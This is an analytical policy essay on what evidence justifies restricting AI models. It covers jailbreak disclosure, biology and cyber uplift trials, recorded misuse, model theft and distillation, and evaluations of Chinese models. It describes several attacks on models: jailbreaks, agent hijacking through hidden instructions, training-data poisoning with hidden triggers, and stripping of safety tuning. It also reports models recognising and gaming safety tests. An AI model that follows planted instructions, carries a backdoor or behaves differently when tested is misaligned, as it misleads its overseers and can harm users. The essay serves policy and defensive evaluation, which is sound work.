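A researcher who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer privately, submit it to a bug bounty, or publish it.

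Telling the developer privately is safest for the public if the developer responds. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass private reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

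Bug bounties give people who find jailbreaks some reason not to sell them to criminals. But the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for biological and chemical misuse require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such agreements stop researchers from warning governments or other developers. They also write that the company receiving a report grades it by criteria the researcher cannot see. Officials then learn of a serious jailbreak only if the developer decides it is serious and tells them.

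Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much better terms, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in terms to government pressure after the suspension, not to a difference in danger. Their explanation seems plausible, because a leaked method for making a pathogen could be at least as harmful as a leaked exploit.

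Anyone who finds a jailbreak can publish it in full without permission, and full publication is hard to ignore. But it also lets attackers use the jailbreak before the developer fixes it, so it is the worst of the three options for a technique that gets a model to give dangerous help.

For decades, the compromise in software security has been that whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies, gives them a limited time to repair it, and may then publish. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has been a go-between since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would grade each report, alert every affected developer and the government at the same time, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional stake in how this work is organised. But readers can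 easily confirm their complaint about non-disclosure agreements from the terms they quote.

Governments could fix part of this without waiting for a clearinghouse. US securities rules already bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar rule for AI would let testers show a jailbreak to a regulator while keeping it secret from the public.

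### Legal protection for testers

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of use, so a researcher who reports one is admitting to a violation. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three proposals by Shayne Longpre of MIT, Ruth Appel of Stanford and colleagues. The first is a standard flaw report, which FLARE-AI has since developed further, and the second is a coordination centre much like the clearinghouse. The third is a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.

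A promise not to sue good-faith researchers is easier to keep than a promise not to ban their accounts. Under the proposal, good faith requires, among other things, doing no harm to users, protecting their privacy and reporting responsibly, and a criminal who attacks a hospital meets none of these conditions. The promise about accounts is harder to keep because bans are one of the safeguards against misuse. A developer that sees somebody ask for ransomware forty times can't tell whether he is a researcher, and anybody can claim to be one after a ban. Registering testers in advance would solve most of this problem. The developer, or preferably a clearinghouse that checks identities, could approve testers and mark their accounts, so that monitoring continues but a blocked request doesn't end their work.

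Testers also need somewhere to take a dispute like the one between Pliny and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of this at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received a written statement of what the model was meant to do, had to support their reports with statistics, and could take disagreements to an independent panel. The statement is the most useful part here because it defines what counts as a failure before anyone finds one.

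### Silence and strategic reports

If a report can take a model off the market, some researchers may keep quiet. Many of the people who are best at finding jailbreaks also use these models to defend software. AI Village, a group that has run public events on breaking AI guardrails, helped draft the open letter against the June order and complained in *On Fable and Export Controls* that the order took tools away from defenders. A researcher with those views would be more reluctant to send officials a minor jailbreak than someone who wants the model gone. The threat of a recall may therefore leave officials with a smaller, more hostile and less careful group of informants.

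Developers, too, may avoid looking for risks because they fear a recall or a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies may avoid documenting risks because the records could help someone sue them.

There is little evidence yet on how researchers have reacted. Anthropic opened its more generous cyber programme after the suspension, so government pressure can also make reporting easier. Officials could reduce researchers' fear of reporting jailbreaks by committing in advance to rerun any reported jailbreak themselves and, unless the danger is immediate, to give the developer time to fix it. Researchers would then know that reporting a minor bypass leads to a test and probably a repair.

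Rivals have the opposite incentive. When an order covers only one company's models, as in June, a competitor could gain a great deal from a well-timed report. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, though the public still doesn't know what the other companies that called officials told them. Competitors also have the skill to find real problems and a motive to look hard, so discarding their reports would be foolish.

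Lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, which should deter false reports of jailbreaks. The law helps less against reports that are accurate but selective, such as one about a technique that works equally well on the reporting company's own model. Officials can address this by requiring any company that reports a competitor's jailbreak to run the same prompts on its own products and submit the results, along with the dates when it found the problem and told the developer.

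## What shows that a model gives wrongdoers real help?

Even a fully documented jailbreak proves only that a model produced a certain answer. Five kinds of evidence can help show whether that answer provides uplift, meaning that it helps someone commit a crime.

| Evidence | What a strong result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer test | The model knows things that few people know | Whether anyone could use the knowledge |
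| Simulated task | The model can carry out a series of steps in an artificial setting | Whether it would manage in the real world |
| Expert grading of people's plans | People plan better with the model than without it | Whether the plans would work |
| Randomized trial with real tasks | People succeed more often with the model than without it | Whether newer models or more skilled people would give the same result |
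| Recorded crime | Somebody used the model to do harm | Whether he would have managed without it |

Evidence of uplift gets stronger from the question-and-answer test to the randomized trial. A recorded crime is the best proof that misuse happens, but it is weaker evidence of uplift than a trial because nobody can rerun the crime without the model.

### Tests, simulations and graded plans

Question-and-answer tests are cheap, and developers can repeat them for every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best known, asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Beam, a newer model, also scored very well, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the test does not assess whether a model will help with something harmful, whether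 the laboratory work would succeed, or how much the help improves a user's results. A low score on such a test is stronger evidence that a model gives little real help than a high score is that it gives a lot, since a model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide anyone through the work.

Simulated tasks show whether a model can link many steps together, as Mythos did on UK AISI's cyber ranges. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a similar test in biology, in which AI agents beat the median human expert at tasks such as designing DNA fragments. A laboratory robot then assembled the DNA correctly, using scripts that one of the models had written. A simulation is probably a better guide to hacking than to biology, because a real cyberattack also takes place on computers.

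Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a study by Amazon in which 527 people with little relevant training planned chemical, biological or radiological attacks, or the smuggling of nuclear material. One group used an unreleased frontier model, another used ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

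Amazon counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. Yet the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones. Establishing uplift therefore requires a comparison with people who didn't have the model, because an "expert-level" rating alone doesn't establish it.

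Amazon set its thresholds in advance, which avoids Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's biology tests. It then changed the model and reports that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of whether they would succeed are educated guesses.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on biological work avoids that problem by using safe tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

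For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modeled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA.

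The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew the cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Grew the cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |
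| Estimated success on a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the core set was not significant (*P* = 0.759), and none of the individual tasks showed a significant difference among all participants. But the interval is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Only nine people finished the core set, far fewer than the researchers had planned for when they assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore leaves open whether AI helped, which is a much weaker finding than "AI did not help".

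Other results suggest that AI helps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The 1.42 in the table comes from a statistical model that pools all the tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main result, so it deserves less weight.

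The trial still makes it hard to believe that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary beginner into a virologist within a summer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but the researchers say funders had no authority over its design.

### Why the result doesn't clear newer models or skilled users

The trial ended in August 2025. The models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which hindered people's attempts to assemble DNA. A newer model that gets these right would remove that obstacle, but the trial can't show how much difference this would make. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

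Beginners also struggle to benefit from AI models, because they can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before. Amazon's study can't settle this either, since it excluded people with more training.

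Real attackers would work under different conditions too. Hong's participants had eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, while a determined group could take a year and share the work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial can't show whether AI would help a criminal obtain them.

Trials take so long that they nearly always test older models than the one a regulator is deciding about. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a cybersecurity trial, commissioned by UK AISI, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it could not have measured how much a Mythos-class model helps. Officials can partly make up for the delay by checking what held participants back in the last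 trial and testing whether the new model still fails at those points.

### Trials that found more help

Results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI models were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet.

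The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two success rates is closer to 3.5, which is still a large effect. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts without it scored 22.2%, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

The sample was small, and only ten people answered the written questions. The advantage also disappeared on one long virology problem, where people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. The researchers gave everyone the paper describing the method, and they suspect this removed the need to search, where AI would have helped. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

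Both trials used models from about the same time, so the difference in their results probably comes from the tasks. AI seems to help much more with finding and analysing information than with hands-on work. But Chan and colleagues caution against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. They also cite an analysis that argues researchers overstate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is, and that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus.

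UK AISI reports stronger effects in biology. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than non-experts with only the internet. It also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Without a comparison group, the second finding is weak evidence of uplift, because five of Hong's participants completed the core set without any AI.

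A large uplift in the laboratory might not increase the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is a judgement, and the same forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group in the original trial to complete the core set, about five times the actual share.

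### What developers have recorded

Hackers have left more evidence than would-be bioterrorists. In its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, Anthropic said that a hacker had used its coding tool to steal data from organisations and extort them. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign affected at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The amounts the hacker received may have been very different.

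Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers persuaded Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 targets, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work. It does not measure uplift, because a state might have been able to staff the same operation with people.

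Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to test whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer could. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and took email records from at least eight.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

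Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. It can count the stolen records, but it has to guess what the same people would have done without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and the company accepts that criminals worked this way before AI. The speed of the attacks makes some uplift likely, though no one can say how much. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

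All the hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The public record therefore contains no case of the harm that the June order was meant to prevent, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period. The cases also show how much damage people can do with weaker models that the order did not cover.

### What outsiders could check

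The Japan Times and Paul, Weiss both attribute their figures to Anthropic, so their coverage repeats the company's numbers accurately but doesn't independently confirm them.

A Microsoft report from July 2026 offers better support for Anthropic's description of the method behind some of the Russian-linked group's attacks, in which hackers redirected hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic and sent them malware. But the evidence of Claude's role is in account logs that Anthropic holds. The company also published technical traces that other organisations can look for on their own systems.

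Victims usually know what they lost but not which tools the attackers used. A developer can read what an attacker typed but may not know whether it was true. For example, Anthropic reports that hackers who broke into an energy company "claimed" they could control car chargers in customers' homes. An authority with legal powers could match the developer's logs with the victim's records, and the two together would be far stronger evidence than either alone.

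### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

Others blamed AI before the facts were known. On 30 October, four days before Binance published its findings, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a commentator who saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was making hacking "so much easier". Zhao has a reason to prefer that explanation, because it makes the loss look less like the exchange's own failure.

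Binance's account describes a mostly conventional attack:

1. In June an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common programming tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallet team.
2. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job interview and sent him an assignment that contained malicious code.
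3. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools as part of reaching two more engineers' computers.
4. They then drained the money through an engineer's computer.

In the June hack of Binance, the AI tool was only the bait, and an advertisement for any other popular program might have worked as well. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, instead attributes the hack to staff who programmed with AI.

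Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues that only the hackers' use of Binance's own AI was new. He says of the other steps that "none of it required a model", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He is probably right, since criminals used fake recruiters and poisoned software long before capable models existed. But the hackers could still have used a model to write their messages or code faster, and Binance would have had no way of knowing. Segal also has a commercial interest, because his company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls.

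Even if AI made the theft easier, restricting a model might not have prevented it. A rule that kept criminals from using frontier models would not have removed a tool that Binance had given its own staff.

In other cases, investigators have inferred AI use from the quality of the attack. After two cryptocurrency thefts totaling almost $600 million in April, an investigator at the forensics firm TRM Labs thought the hackers had very likely used AI because their methods had improved so much, the Miami Herald reported. That suspicion is reasonable, but hiring better hackers could also explain the improvement. Account logs or a seized computer would be much better evidence.

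Such suspicions can end up in official-looking statistics. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (OECD, 2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The stated reason for including the case is that a press article linked AI tools to the hacks. A regulator's count of such entries may therefore reflect journalists' guesses.

### When an empty record is reassuring

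A lack of known misuse cases is stronger evidence that misuse is rare when somebody was more likely to notice the harm. Suppose ten people a year use a model to do serious damage, and investigators have a 10% chance of tracing each case to the model. The chance that they trace none of the ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a year with no known cases would not be surprising. If they have a 50% chance of tracing each case, the chance that they trace none falls to about 0.1%, and a year with no known cases is strong evidence that fewer than ten people a year misuse the model this way.

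The true number of cases is unknown, but there are reasons to think the known cases are an undercount. Victims can't see an attacker's prompts, and developers have no logs from people who run open-weight models themselves. Harm also takes time to appear. The Binance hackers began in June and took the money in October, so a model used to prepare a similar attack might look harmless for months after its release.

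When disasters are rare, a short period without one proves little about a model's risk, even if every disaster would be detected. If a model led to one biological attack every two years on average, there would be a 61% chance of none in its first year.

A developer's report that it found no misuse is more informative if the developer has measured how much its monitoring misses. Testers could stage misuse through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many cases the team catches. If it catches 45 of 50 staged cases and finds no real ones, the regulator has useful evidence, at least about the kinds of misuse the testers thought of. Outside reviewers could also examine a random sample of logs, and police could routinely look for AI use when they seize a suspect's computer. But monitoring covers only the copies of a model that the developer runs itself, so logs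 that show no misuse are no evidence about what people do with a stolen copy.

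## What shows that a model has been stolen, altered or stripped of its safeguards?

People call a model "compromised" when somebody has stolen it, used it without permission, planted hidden behaviour in it during training, or removed its safety tuning. These problems leave different evidence.

| What happened | Traces, and who holds them | Grounds for suspicion | Firm finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used the model | Login and usage logs, held by the developer and its vendors | Screenshots, or activity on an account that should be idle | Logs that match the outsiders' own record of a session |
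| Somebody copied the parameters | Records of large transfers, held by the developer and its cloud provider | A transfer that nobody can explain | A copy elsewhere with matching parameters |
| Somebody planted hidden behaviour | Training data, held by the developer, and the parameters themselves | Odd behaviour in one narrow situation | A trigger that reliably produces the behaviour when others test it |
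| Somebody removed the safety tuning | The altered copy, held by whoever made it | An advertisement for an "uncensored" version | A side-by-side test against the original |

An official needs to know whether a report alleges unauthorised access to a model or theft of its parameters, because the remedies differ. A developer can end unauthorised access by closing an account, but nobody can recall stolen parameters.

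### Who got into Mythos?

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its limited release. According to Fortune (2026), the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew from data that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. In Tom's Hardware's slightly different account, the contractor's worker got in first and then let colleagues in.

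Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic Reviews Reported Access to Restricted AI Model*. A live demonstration is much harder to fake than a screenshot, especially if the reporter chooses the prompt.

Anthropic confirmed less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson said the breach had stayed within the vendor's environment and had not affected any Anthropic systems. Even if this is true, it offers limited reassurance, because strangers could have used the model for two weeks without touching any other Anthropic system.

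Several important facts remained unknown in April:

- who the users were, and how many had access
- what they asked the model to do (Bloomberg reported that they had not used it for cyberattacks, but outsiders could not check this)
- whether they had also reached other Anthropic models, as some reports claimed according to Just Security
- whether they still had access, as Bloomberg reported

None of these reports describes a theft of the model's parameters, although Fortune wrote that the model had "leaked". Someone who gains access to a model through a vendor can send it requests and read the answers, but loses that access when the vendor closes the account. It is unclear whether this episode was connected to the White House's later suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, because officials never named the group.

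An authority should ask for the vendor's login records, which may show who logged in, and Anthropic's usage logs, which show what those people typed. Together, they could settle most of these questions.

### Stolen parameters and copied answers

Stealing a model's parameters means moving a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A developer that limits and records outgoing traffic therefore has a good chance of noticing. An unusual transfer could still be a backup or a mistake, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove theft.

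If investigators recover a suspected copy, they can compare its parameters with the original's. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately won't match. Even if the thief has trained the copy further, its parameters will usually be far closer to the original's than chance could explain. Theft is much harder to prove when the thief keeps the copy hidden and sells only its answers, because a model that isn't a copy may give similar answers.

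One of those reasons is distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, which takes tens of thousands of queries according to MeriTalk. The resulting model has its own parameters. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. The Decoder suggests that this fits the accusation, because a model that had learned mostly from Claude's answers on other subjects would have the same pattern of results. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking skills.

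Account logs would be better evidence of distillation, particularly if they showed many linked accounts sending systematic questions. Anthropic holds those logs and competes with Moonshot, so an authority should examine them itself. If the logged answers matched Moonshot's training data, that would be close to proof.

### How few documents it takes to plant a behaviour

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Anyone who can get text into a model's training data can try to plant one. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

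Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size. At 1,000 tokens each, those documents would make up about a millionth of the largest dataset.

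In the main experiments, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. A subtler behaviour might need more documents or disappear during later safety tuning, and frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. But the team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

This result applies to American models at least as well as to Chinese ones, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to distrust the Chinese ones. It matters more for outsiders than for developers, because an outsider might only have to publish a few hundred web pages and wait for some company to collect them for training. A developer that wants a backdoor in its own model controls the whole training process and doesn't need to know how few documents suffice.

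### Why ordinary tests miss it

A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it by accident. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. Until the tester finds the trigger, the model may pass every test, since it behaves normally without it.

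Investigators can search the training data for strange repeated phrases or look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. Usually only the developer has the training data, but anyone can study the internal activity of an open-weight model, so outsiders can examine this more thoroughly in a Chinese open-weight model than in a closed American one.

A model that behaves well in tests and badly in use doesn't necessarily have a backdoor, because it may have recognised the tests and behaved differently in them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

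The most suggestive public finding about a Chinese model concerns Alibaba's coding model, Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. If that is a relative increase, a flaw rate of 30%, for example, would rise to about 36%.

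A difference like this is a good reason to keep the model away from defence software. It is weaker evidence of sabotage, because a model can pick up such a pattern from its training text without anyone intending it. To establish intent, investigators would need training records or messages from inside Alibaba. They could also learn a lot by running the same prompts on American models and changing only the customer's nationality.

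A Chinese government-run platform has made a similar accusation about Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic. It warned that versions of the tool could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic rejects the word "backdoor" and says the code was meant to detect prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude. No public independent audit has shown that it allowed remote control or stole source code, according to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide*. Investigators can read ordinary software like this line by line, which nobody can yet do with a model's parameters.

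### Why safety tuning may not survive release

Safety tuning adjusts the same parameters that hold everything else a model has learned. Anyone who has those parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, or suppress the internal activity that leads to refusals, a technique called abliteration. Further training for an innocent purpose, such as customer service, can also weaken refusals.

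The other safeguards are even easier to remove, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. A developer's claim that its open-weight model refuses dangerous requests may be accurate, but it applies only to the original copy.

Altering a model privately leaves no trace that a regulator could find. People do publish altered copies, and a tester can easily confirm that such a copy answers requests that the original refuses. But an altered copy may exist even if nobody has published one. Officials should therefore assume that capable attackers can remove the safety tuning, and ask what the model can do without it.

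### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

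The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. Hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in the simulations. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

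These measured differences are large, and gave companies a good reason not to build agents on those models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick went further when he announced the results, saying they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of one company's models can't show that about a whole country's models, as CAISI's later work illustrates.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) found much better defences in a Chinese model. None of 31 public hijacking attacks ever succeeded against GLM-5.2, but attacks developed by CAISI's automated red-teaming system succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

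GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI put the model's cyber capabilities at about the level of Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models' safeguards through their developers' services, with classifiers on where the developer used them. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but a poor one of how well each company trained its model to refuse, because the American models had extra protection. CAISI notes that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it left the model's safety tuning in place.

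Two weeks later the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the 32-step simulated network attack that UK AISI had used for Mythos, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

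CAISI's September assessment found that GLM-5.3 is an even more capable open-weight model. None of the published results on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 includes a search for hidden triggers, so they cannot show whether any of these three models has a backdoor.

### The House chairs' case

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to Huawei equipment, which US carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings.

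US lawmakers have strong evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models, since it comes from the companies. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Dependence is a commercial and strategic risk, but it doesn't show that a model is defective.

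| Claim about Chinese models | What the evidence establishes | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Users can strip the safeguards for a few thousand dollars | Users can remove an open-weight model's safety tuning | That this is a Chinese problem, since American open-weight models have it too |
| They help attackers | A hacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks | That he could not have used another model |
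| Developers copied American models | Federal investigators found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, according to the committees | That copying made the models unsafe to use |
| They may hide dangerous behaviour | Ordinary tests could miss it | That anyone has planted it |
| They expose American data to Beijing | Data sent to a server in China is at risk | That the risk is the same when a company runs the model at home |

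The committees concede that Airbnb substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China by running its models on servers in the United States.

The committees also write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to lag safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Outside estimates are close to that figure. The AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for open models released in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The committees are right that such a lag isn't safe if frontier capabilities were already dangerous six months ago, but that would be equally true of an American open-weight model.

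Country of origin is still relevant evidence. Beijing has a motive to plant hidden behaviour, and the committees document state funding and state-owned shareholders at leading Chinese developers, which give it influence. An official can reasonably examine these developers' models more closely than others and keep them out of weapons systems in the meantime. But Beijing would have the same motive and influence if none of the models had a backdoor, so these facts can't establish that a particular model has one.

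*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees make 12 recommendations. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but would also have the government evaluate the models systematically and create an "AI bill of materials" to show which models a product contains. Evaluation would produce the evidence that the case for a ban currently lacks. Chinese industry experts quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), had already dismissed the inquiry in August as politically driven. That is also an accusation about motive, and it does not address the test results.

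The report has a classified annex. If the annex describes a working trigger or a tampered training run, the government's case is far stronger than the public version suggests, but the companies that would have to replace their models cannot check that evidence.

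## How strong should the evidence be before a model is restricted?

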